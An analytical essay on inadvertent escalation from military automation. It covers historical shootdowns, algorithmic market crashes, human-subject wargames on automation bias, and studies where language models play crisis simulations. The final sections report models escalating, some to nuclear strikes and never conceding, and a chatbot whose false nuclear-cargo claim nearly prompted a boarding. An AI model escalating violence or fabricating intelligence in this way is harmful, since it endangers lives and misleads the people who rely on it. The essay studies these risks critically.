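Another ship did reach the right answer. The captain of the frigate USS Sides noticed the steady climb and the absence of any fighter's radar signals, and concluded that the plane was an airliner. According to Cox, he didn't tell Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than he had. (He also wasn't in the middle of a gunfight.)

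People had already escalated the conflict before the airliner took off. Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats after its helicopter reported coming under fire. After the shootdown, Iranian commanders told the boats to break off and search for survivors. Cox says Iranians still believe the attack was deliberate. Iran therefore mistook an accident for an intentional act, as escalation theorists warn can happen, but did not widen the war. However, Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of fighting Iraq, and it accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution about two weeks later. A stronger or more confident rival might have responded differently.

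The first American explanation gave Iran little reason to believe the shootdown was an accident. Crowe initially said the plane had been diving, at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry contradicted him on all three points, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

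During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The system that should have identified the plane as friendly also failed. The battery needed a human's approval to fire, and the operator gave it. Both crew members died.

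Scharre cites a review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which found that the identification system had performed badly in many exercises before the war. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question".

Commanders responded by keeping the batteries on standby so that they couldn't fire automatically. On 2 April, another battery's system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but it was also in automatic mode, so it fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators couldn't establish why the missile homed in on that plane, though it may have locked on to the nearest aircraft.

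An operator who believes a missile is heading for the battery has very little time to decide, so both mistakes are understandable. Scharre counts both as cases with a human in the loop, but that label fits the second one badly, because the operator hadn't approved an attack and the battery was behaving more like an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriots' eleven engagements in the war. Yet coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past 60 batteries, which gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for an enemy. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy targets, a system can classify friendly aircraft correctly almost every time and still be wrong in nearly one engagement in five. Autonomous patrols in peacetime would encounter an even smaller share of enemies.

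Scharre argues that the human operators stopped the errors from multiplying. A fully autonomous Patriot might have misidentified the next plane in the same way and kept firing until it ran out of missiles. This is plausible for the Tornado case, because a similar incident almost happened a day later. A Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar, though nobody died. Since everyone involved was on the same side, we can learn a good deal from the Patriot cases about faulty weapons and operators who trust them, but almost nothing about how a rival government would respond.

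### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Financial markets provide better records of what happens when automated systems react to one another. The official account of the best-known case is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two American financial regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. The main share indices were already down more than 4 per cent that day when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. Writers on autonomous weapons often give a larger figure for the rapid fall. Scharre puts it at nearly 10 per cent in minutes, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* puts it at over 9 per cent in five minutes. Both figures seem to include the slower fall earlier in the day.

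The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target each minute was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster.

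For a rough calculation, suppose that each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in the same minute, counting the original sale. Under that rule, the program then sells an extra 0.09 × *m* contracts in the next minute, so its selling grows by itself only if *m* is more than about 11. That would be a lot of trading for one sale, but the fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 while adding only about 200 to their holdings. A rule that also took price into account could have broken the loop.

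By 2:45:28, the volume of buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of its level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop. Many individual shares continued to fall after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled such trades in 286 securities, according to the SEC.

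Using records of every trade in the E-mini, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that fast traders' programs responded to prices during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. Short-term traders as a group never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. So the crash could happen without any program malfunctioning or changing its behaviour. This supports the basic idea behind a flash war, but it also suggests that the crash came less from algorithms reacting to one another than from one very large order in a market that was running out of buyers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls high-frequency algorithms the primary drivers of the crash, which is hard to reconcile with the regulators' account.

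Deliberate provocation may also have played a part. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market through automated trades, and a senior regulator said he was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance that contributed to the crash. An enemy who understood how a fleet's software responded could try something similar.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million after a software error on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on only seven of its eight trading servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software switched on old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when it had bought or sold enough. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer requests.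 Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had acted on them. Once the losses began, staff guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to malfunction too.

This was closer to a runaway weapon than to a flash war, because the fault was within one firm and the other traders' programs only took the other side of its orders.

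### How far the comparison with war holds

No authority can halt two opposing armies the way an exchange halts trading, so the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests a treaty requiring circuit breakers in all military AI. These would pause attacks when a measure of escalation rises too quickly. The measure might combine the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the types of weapons in use. The Center admits that an aggressor might learn to stay below the threshold. Each army would also be measuring the fighting with its own sensors, so one side might pause while the other kept shooting.

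The five-second pause in Chicago nevertheless suggests that an automatic limit can help even when people have no time to find out what has gone wrong. The pause presumably helped because new buy orders could arrive while no trades were taking place. We can't be certain that it caused the recovery, but trading stopped just as the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011). Knight's staff had three quarters of an hour to intervene, but they made things worse because they didn't understand the failure.

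Markets can also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash, but after Knight's failure they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and the firm had to absorb most of its losses. Deaths in a military accident can't be reversed, even if a navy pays compensation for a trawler it attacked by mistake.

In other ways, war seems safer than markets. Traders connect to the same exchanges and react to the same prices almost immediately, and some programs are designed to carry price changes from one market to another. Opposing armed forces keep their systems separate, so a fault in one navy's software can affect the other navy only if it leads to something the other side can detect, such as a shot or a sudden turn. The false alarm of 1983 did not spread this way because the Soviet forces did nothing in response that the Americans could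 have noticed.

The Flash Crash is good evidence that programs can produce a result nobody wanted without any of them malfunctioning. We can't use it to estimate how often this would happen between armed forces, because military programs are connected so differently from trading programs.

### Whether such failures can be prevented

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will always have accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

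Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal caused two cooling pumps to shut down. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one. Each failure was minor and fixable, but Perrow thought nobody could have predicted the combination.

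Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, reached a more hopeful view in the 1980s by studying organisations that rarely had accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier crews. These "high reliability organisations" train constantly, have people check one another's work, encourage staff to report mistakes, and let junior members stop a dangerous operation. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces. His conclusion was closer to Perrow's, because he found many near-accidents and many organisations that covered up their mistakes instead of learning from them.

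The failures in this section give each theory some support. Better discipline would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because exercises had already exposed the fault in the identification system. It might also have saved Knight if someone had read the emails. The second Patriot shootdown looks more like Perrow's kind of accident. Standby mode was a safety measure, but it required the operator to switch the battery to "ready". That change, combined with the automatic setting and a false radar track, launched a missile.

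Perrow's theory is weak as a forecast because an accident that is inevitable over a long enough period could come next month or in five hundred years. The Berkeley findings may not apply to autonomous weapons. Carrier crews launch and recover aircraft thousands of times and learn from small mistakes, but Patriot batteries engaged only eleven targets in the whole invasion, and two rival swarms would have no practice together. The crews also earned their safety record mostly in work that no enemy was trying to disrupt.

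Shared software, like that of the four boats in the strait, adds to the difficulty. Scharre points out that thousands of identical drones could all make the same error in the same way, which thousands of gunners are unlikely to do. An organisation can reduce this risk by using different software in different units, though this is more expensive and less efficient.

### What a record with little escalation can show

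None of these military failures led to a wider war, but similar errors preceded a major escalation in Vietnam. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a torpedo attack, mainly because their crews had misinterpreted radar and sonar readings. The United States bombed North Vietnam in response, and within days Congress authorised the use of force in the region. Historians now generally agree that the attack never happened. President Lyndon Johnson's administration may have been looking for a reason to act, so the false readings weren't the only cause of the escalation.

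Even if no past failure had led to escalation, the risk could still be substantial. Suppose, for example, that historians found 30 independent failures of automated military systems, none of which led to escalation. If each failure had a chance *p* of causing escalation, the probability of seeing none in 30 failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. That is 74 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, and still 21 per cent if *p* is 5 per cent, so such a record would not be surprising even if one failure in twenty caused escalation. The probability drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. The record would therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of escalation is below roughly 10 per cent per failure. Dividing three by the number of failures gives approximately the same limit.

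This is only an upper limit, and the true figure could be far smaller. Historians would need about 300 incidents that did not escalate to bring the limit down to 1 per cent, and even that might not be low enough. If autonomous weapons caused 100 serious incidents a year and each had a 1 per cent chance of escalating, the chance of at least one escalation in a year would be 63 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the incidents are independent, but real ones tend to cluster. Suppose the 30 failures came from six crises, and in each crisis the same cautious leaders handled all five. There would then be only six independent observations, and the upper limit would rise to 39 per cent.

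The known cases are also not a random sample. Armed forces keep many failures secret, especially those that caused no visible harm. If the archives hold 60 more such failures, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. The bias can also go the other way, because history books may record a failure that helped to start a war as an enemy attack. The evidence about the Gulf of Tonkin took decades to come out. Researchers could reduce both problems by starting from military maintenance and incident logs instead of famous cases, though few governments would open them.

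## Experiments and wargames with human players

Experiments and wargames let researchers create a crisis themselves, so gaps in the historical record matter less. Researchers can choose the players, decide how the machines behave, and record every decision, including those that have no effect. The drawback is that players make these decisions with no lives at stake.

Researchers have long disagreed about how to study such decisions. At RAND in the 1950s, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), one group treated nuclear deterrence as a problem for game theory and economic models. Another group, made up of social scientists, thought it depended on intuition and judgement, and used political wargames to study them. Recent work on military AI includes both controlled experiments with hundreds of participants and games in which a few experts talk through a crisis.

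### RAND's wargame, and what one game can tell us

In 2020, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory report that draws on a wargame about AI and autonomous weapons. The conflict in the game escalated inadvertently, which the researchers attributed to the speed of the autonomous systems.

The players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. In the strait, the captain could do the same by letting the four boats fire without approval and telling the rival navy about it. The captain might then be unable to stop the boats in time, which makes the threat convincing but also dangerous. However, a real rival would have only the captain's word that the boats could fire without approval.

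Schwartz and Horowitz found some support for this logic in survey experiments reported in 2025. They described a Russian invasion of Estonia to British members of parliament and members of the public, and varied how Russia would carry out a nuclear threat. Respondents tended to find the threat more credible if an automated system would launch the weapons. But they faced no consequences for their answers, and a minister who believed such a threat might still refuse to back down.

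One escalation in one game is very weak evidence of how likely escalation is. A game with only a 5 per cent chance of escalating would still escalate about one time in twenty, so a single escalation rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only chances below 5 per cent. The true chance could be anywhere from there to 100 per cent. Three escalations in ten plays would narrow the range only to between about 7 and 65 per cent. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that small numbers of plays and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming.

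Playing a game more times would also show only how often that game escalates. Its designers decide how quickly autonomous weapons shoot back and what the weapons treat as an attack. If these rules produce a combined response factor above 1, as in the earlier model of an exchange of fire, the game will tend to escalate, and the players' behaviour may have little effect on that.

A single game can still reveal a route to escalation that nobody had thought of. Wong's players treated a boat's autonomy setting as a way to threaten someone, while an engineer would probably add one to cope with jamming or a shortage of operators. A navy can plan for such threats without knowing how often they will happen.

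### A rival whose AI is a mystery

*Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis simulations with a more controlled design, which CSIS ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. All played as Green State, a fictional country that had promised to defend its small ally Orange State against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how its leaders used it.

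In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which ranged from quiet diplomacy to military pressure. In the second, Purple fired 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State. Half got through, killing four of Green's military advisers and up to 20 Orange personnel. In the third, Purple attacked Green itself, including its early-warning radars and the airfields where it kept most of its bombers. The players didn't know that the researchers had scripted all of Purple's moves to make the crisis worse.

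The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military responses, in how forceful their first responses were, in which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear war in the second and third rounds. The one significant difference was in their choice of conventional response in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI mostly chose limited strikes. The others hit back harder, though without nuclear weapons, and some argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate".

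CSIS takes the similar behaviour as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but 29 players are too few to support that conclusion. Even if knowing about the rival's AI cut the share of players choosing a military response from 50 to 30 per cent, a standard statistical test with 14 or 15 players in each group would detect the difference only about one time in five. Players in the same room also discussed their choices, so the 29 decisions weren't fully independent.

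The positive result is also uncertain. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. If none of the differences were real and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 26 per cent chance of at least one appearing significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment can test whether ignorance about a rival's AI makes players more aggressive, but not whether the AI itself does. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. CSIS acknowledges that future games should include a rival without AI.

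The CSIS results don't contradict RAND's, because a flash war could not have happened in the CSIS game. People chose every response from a menu, and no software opened fire before they had decided. Purple also followed a script and couldn't react to anything Green did.

The players' discussions are more informative than the significance tests. Players who knew about Purple's AI considered disrupting the software that helped Purple's leaders make decisions, hoping to slow the crisis down. They were more reluctant to attack data centres, which often stand near power and telecommunications equipment, because Purple might see this as an attack on civilians. In the other group, some players worried that if they cut Purple's communications, its algorithms would give its leaders out-of-date advice. AI may therefore create new targets, and each side could misjudge how seriously the other would take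 an attack on them.

Players who knew about Purple's AI also chose more of the mildest signals in the first round, ten compared with four in the other group. They expected Purple's software to detect faint signals and thought this would help them find a way out of the crisis. RAND's researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of restraint. The players and the researchers may have been thinking of different machines. Software that analyses intelligence for a government could well notice a small troop withdrawal, while the software on an armed boat might not recognise a warning shot.

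### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Uncrewed weapons might make clashes more common but each clash less likely to escalate. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg examined the second effect by putting groups of national security professionals through the same crisis, except that some groups lost a drone and others lost an aircraft with people aboard. The groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint. This fits the American reaction to the loss of the Reaper over the Black Sea, but the wargame is stronger evidence than any single incident because only the type of aircraft varied.

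The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* reaches a similar conclusion, based on a workshop and scenario exercises with experts. One question was whether an enemy might use a specialised nuclear weapon to disable military AI with an electromagnetic pulse. The report concludes that using AI doesn't make such an attack more likely, and that what matters is the choice of target, the physical damage and the number of casualties. AI's speed and opacity do leave more room for misjudgement, according to the report.

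There is less evidence on whether uncrewed weapons make clashes more common, but two tactical games at RAND suggest they do. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial board game to simulate fighting between a company of American troops and Russian forces. Players often used robotic vehicles explicitly as bait, which few commanders would do with a crewed vehicle. This may save lives on a battlefield, but in a disputed strait it invites the other side to fire the first shot.

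The same games also showed another reason to take people out of the loop. Opponents could easily exploit the weaknesses of remotely steered vehicles, and the rules allowed countermeasures such as jamming. Fully autonomous vehicles did better. A commander whose remote-controlled boats keep losing contact might therefore let them choose their own targets, even if reaction time is not a concern.

We can't combine these findings into an estimate of how many clashes would grow into wider fights. Lin-Greenberg's players responded to a loss he had written into the scenario, and Tarraf and colleagues studied a battle in progress, so these games can't show how often such losses would occur or such battles would start.

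### Accepting or rejecting a machine's advice

Whether human leaders escalate a war may depend on whether people believe information from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all aged 25 or younger and had some university education.

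Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each plane was friendly or hostile. In most cases an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as an AI or as a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was wrong about half the time.

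Following wrong advice from the AI counted as automation bias, and not following correct advice counted as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is reliable. The main results come from the easier pictures, where participants could see everything they needed to answer correctly.

| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in untimed practice | 52% | 77% |
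| Automation bias, as a share of trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Automation bias when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI, the cadets' odds of doing so were about 60 per cent lower, though the true reduction could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

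Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. Differences in skill may also have contributed. On the practice pictures, which had only two possible answers, members of the public were right 52 per cent of the time. That is little better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice, while the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgment. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people learned more about AI in between.

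The figures for algorithm aversion are probably misleading. Participants counted as following advice only if they switched to a new answer. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier pictures that came with any AI advice (half of 2,360 trials, times 44 per cent, is 519). So the 516 trials seem to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly identified a plane, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms.

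The size of the result supports this suspicion. The AI was right in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the researchers counted 229 of those as aversion. If the cadets had really been rejecting the advice, they would have rejected it in 89 per cent of the trials where it was correct. Kahn and colleagues do caution that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

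The cadets' reluctance to change their answers did not come from a particular dislike of machines. They switched after 6.5 per cent of the AI's recommendations and 6.1 per cent of the human analyst's, a difference small enough to be chance. Sensibly, they responded more to the adviser's record, switching 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in training. Members of the public showed no such pattern.

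An adviser that is wrong half the time is also a poor model of a mature weapon system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has watched a system identify a thousand targets correctly may not check the next one. If so, the experiment understates the danger from accurate systems, which are the ones armed forces are most likely to rely on.

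### Soldiers deciding on air strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. The main result, which Schneier (2026) highlighted in *AI for Military Support*, goes against the common fear of automation bias. Participants tended to distrust the AI, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, participants became less averse to them and considered them more carefully.

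The two studies set different tasks, which might explain part of the difference in emphasis. A plane in a picture is either friendly or hostile, so agreeing with a good adviser leads to the right answer. With an air strike, a soldier can accept that the software has identified the target correctly and still think that too many bystanders would die. The same objection would apply to the human analysts' recommendations in the experiments, so it can't by itself explain the distrust of the AI. But soldiers may hold software to a higher standard than a colleague when bystanders' lives are at stake, even if both are equally accurate.

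Experience and presentation also affect how people use an AI's recommendations. Hood (2023), a controlled study for the US National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when the recommendations were easier to explain. Yet people who rated themselves as experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Non-experts accepted more of the AI's recommendations when it presented them differently each time. A designer could therefore change how much people trust a system without making it more reliable. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or very demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

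Whether distrust of machines prevents escalation depends on what the machine recommends. If the software proposes a strike, an officer who distrusts it and refuses prevents escalation, as may have happened when Petrov dismissed the Soviet alarm. But if the software indicates that an approaching plane is harmless, an officer who ignores it may shoot down an airliner.

Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as an example of this second kind of mistake. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. According to the official inquiry, however, Aegis couldn't identify the type of aircraft and Captain Rogers relied on his crew's false reports, so he may never have had a correct answer from the machine to reject.

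### Advice that people don't recognise as a machine's

The participants in these experiments knew when advice came from an AI, but the officers who nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 apparently did not. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which relays CNN's reporting, an analyst gave a chatbot the ship's manifest and some classified intelligence. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely and discovered that the claim had come from a chatbot.

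The analyst's behaviour looks like automation bias. But everyone else was relying on what seemed to be a colleague's work, so distrusting algorithms couldn't have protected them. Researchers could test this by passing an AI's mistake along a chain of people in which only the first person knows its source. Because the account of the episode relies on CNN's anonymous sources, such a test would also show whether it was a rare event or one to expect regularly.

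A low rate of automation bias can still produce many mistakes if software proposes enough targets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes between how decision-support systems affect people's judgement and how they increase the number of targets and the speed of attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 5 per cent are wrong. If officers follow 8 per cent of the wrong recommendations, roughly the cadets' rate, they approve four mistaken attacks a day. With the same error rates, a headquarters that could examine only 50 targets a day would approve one mistaken attack every five days.

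There may also be fewer people to notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the Maven system needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that relied on more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. Even if the smaller team is just as careful, it may no longer include a sceptic who would have questioned a decision.

### Players with nothing to lose

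Most wargames push players towards action. Players usually want to do something, and a game in which everyone waits for more information is dull for them and of little use to the organisers. In the CSIS game, every player had to choose three responses in the first round. Some of the options were mild, but players could not choose to do nothing.

The stakes are also tiny. West Point offered its cadets bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course mark for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the planes correctly. Nobody dies when a player bombs an airfield, which probably makes players bolder than real leaders would be. But fear can also make people aggressive. The crew of the Vincennes misread their displays during a gunfight, and a twelve-minute survey can't reproduce that kind of pressure. We therefore can't assume that real crises would be calmer than the games.

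The players may also differ from the people who would make these decisions in a war. The cadets averaged about 22 years old and will spend years as junior officers, who may have to decide whether a contact is hostile but won't decide whether to bomb another country. CSIS recruited players with more experience but wanted more players from outside the United States. A Chinese or Iranian officer might see a threat where an American sees a routine patrol, and inadvertent escalation depends on such differences.

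Comparisons between groups are less vulnerable to these problems than the results of a single game. If every player is a little too eager to act, both groups in an experiment will probably be too aggressive by a similar amount, and the difference between them may still be about right. That is a good reason to give more weight to Lin-Greenberg's finding about drones than to the escalation in RAND's game. But a lack of real stakes can distort a comparison if it affects one group more than the other. No airman died in Lin-Greenberg's games, so the difference between responses to losing a drone and losing a crew may well be larger in a real crisis than in the games.

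## Language models as players in simulated crises

Researchers have also run crisis games in which language models make the decisions instead of people. These games matter because armed forces have begun to use language models for advice and planning. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning in July 2023. The Maven targeting system now reportedly includes Claude.

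Language models don't guide most drones, though. The program that steers an armed boat and recognises a target works mainly from camera and radar data. So if a language model orders a nuclear strike in a game, we learn little about whether the boats in the strait would start a flash war. We may learn something about human escalation, in which leaders act on a machine's advice, but the games leave out the official who would read that advice and decide whether to follow it.

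### The first simulations

Rivera and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing one day. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model then summarised the consequences. Each model ran ten simulations from each of three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack).

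The researchers gave every action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping things as they are, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. A nation that took two de-escalating actions and one non-violent escalating action in a turn would score 8 for that turn.

All five models escalated at the start, and none of them de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Average scores were higher at the end than at the beginning, but most of the increases were small enough to be due to chance. The largest was GPT-3.5's in the peaceful scenario, from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156 per cent. (The paper gives 256, which is the final score as a percentage of the first.) In the same scenario, about 0.2 per cent of the actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear action in any scenario.

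The average scores can mislead because they add up actions, so they reflect how many actions a model took as well as how violent those actions were. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4 committed no violence but averaged 9.78, while Llama-2-Chat, which did use force, averaged 4.44. GPT-4 scored higher because it took roughly three times as many actions.

The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, was much more dangerous. It had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear, and its output gave the reason for one attack as "We have it! Let's use it." But picking at random from the 27 actions would select each one about 4 per cent of the time, so some of the nuclear actions may be due to incompetence at the game.

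Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so they couldn't tell whether people would have done any better. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated their own teams and played the same game separately.

The game was also about an autonomous weapon. An American carrier group near Taiwan faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats, and the players recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of what they recommended. It misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players have to plan what to do next.

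The researchers compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Where they did differ, the models were not always more aggressive. All three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to use the AI weapon more often, though only for automated targeting. After the misfire there was no clear pattern. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises the study as finding the models "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, a stronger claim than these results support.

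The models were poor stand-ins for people in other ways. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, and the simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony". Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, although one of the priorities was to avoid an escalating crisis. (The top priority was to protect American lives, which may have outweighed it.)

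The human experts' recommendations didn't change significantly with the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. With only 48 teams, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect, but ideally accuracy and training would have a large one.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, published the best-known of these studies in February 2026. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

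On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intention, which Payne calls the signal, and chose an action that didn't have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions. Each had a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Returning to the starting positions had a value of 0, and a limited nuclear strike had a value of 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their values. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game.

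In the game between two copies of Claude, for example, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn 5 and close to losing. On turn 7 it threatened to destroy its opponent's cities (850), while the opponent threatened only military forces (350). The gap of 500 was enough to win the game outright.

### What the percentages refer to

Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that headlines called the models "bloodthirsty". Several of the study's figures are nearly identical and easy to mix up. Panda and Reddie themselves write that at least one side made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, but the correct figure is 100 per cent.

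| Figure | What it refers to |
| --- | --- |
| 100% of games | At least one side made a nuclear signal, such as putting its weapons on alert |
| 95% (20 of 21 games) | Both sides made nuclear signals |
| 95% (20 of 21 games) | At least one side reached tactical nuclear use (450 or higher) |
| 76% (16 of 21 games) | At least one side reached a strategic nuclear threat (850 or higher) |
| 75% (6 of 8 games) | GPT-5.2's share of wins in games with a deadline |

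The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high, because two of the options above 450 are threats rather than strikes. Payne mentions three occasions when a side threatened a strategic strike without anyone having crossed the nuclear threshold, so the number of games with an actual strike could be slightly below 20.

The figure for tactical nuclear use also counts games rather than decisions, and a game contained about 31 decisions on average. Payne lists 28 choices of 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. If both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, that would add 42, for a total of 70 out of roughly 650 decisions, or 11 per cent. If each decision had an independent 9 per cent chance of reaching that level, about 95 per cent of games would include at least one such choice. So the models reached tactical nuclear use in nearly every game but chose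 something milder on most turns.

### Why nobody conceded

The models' options included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting positions, which models did 45 times.

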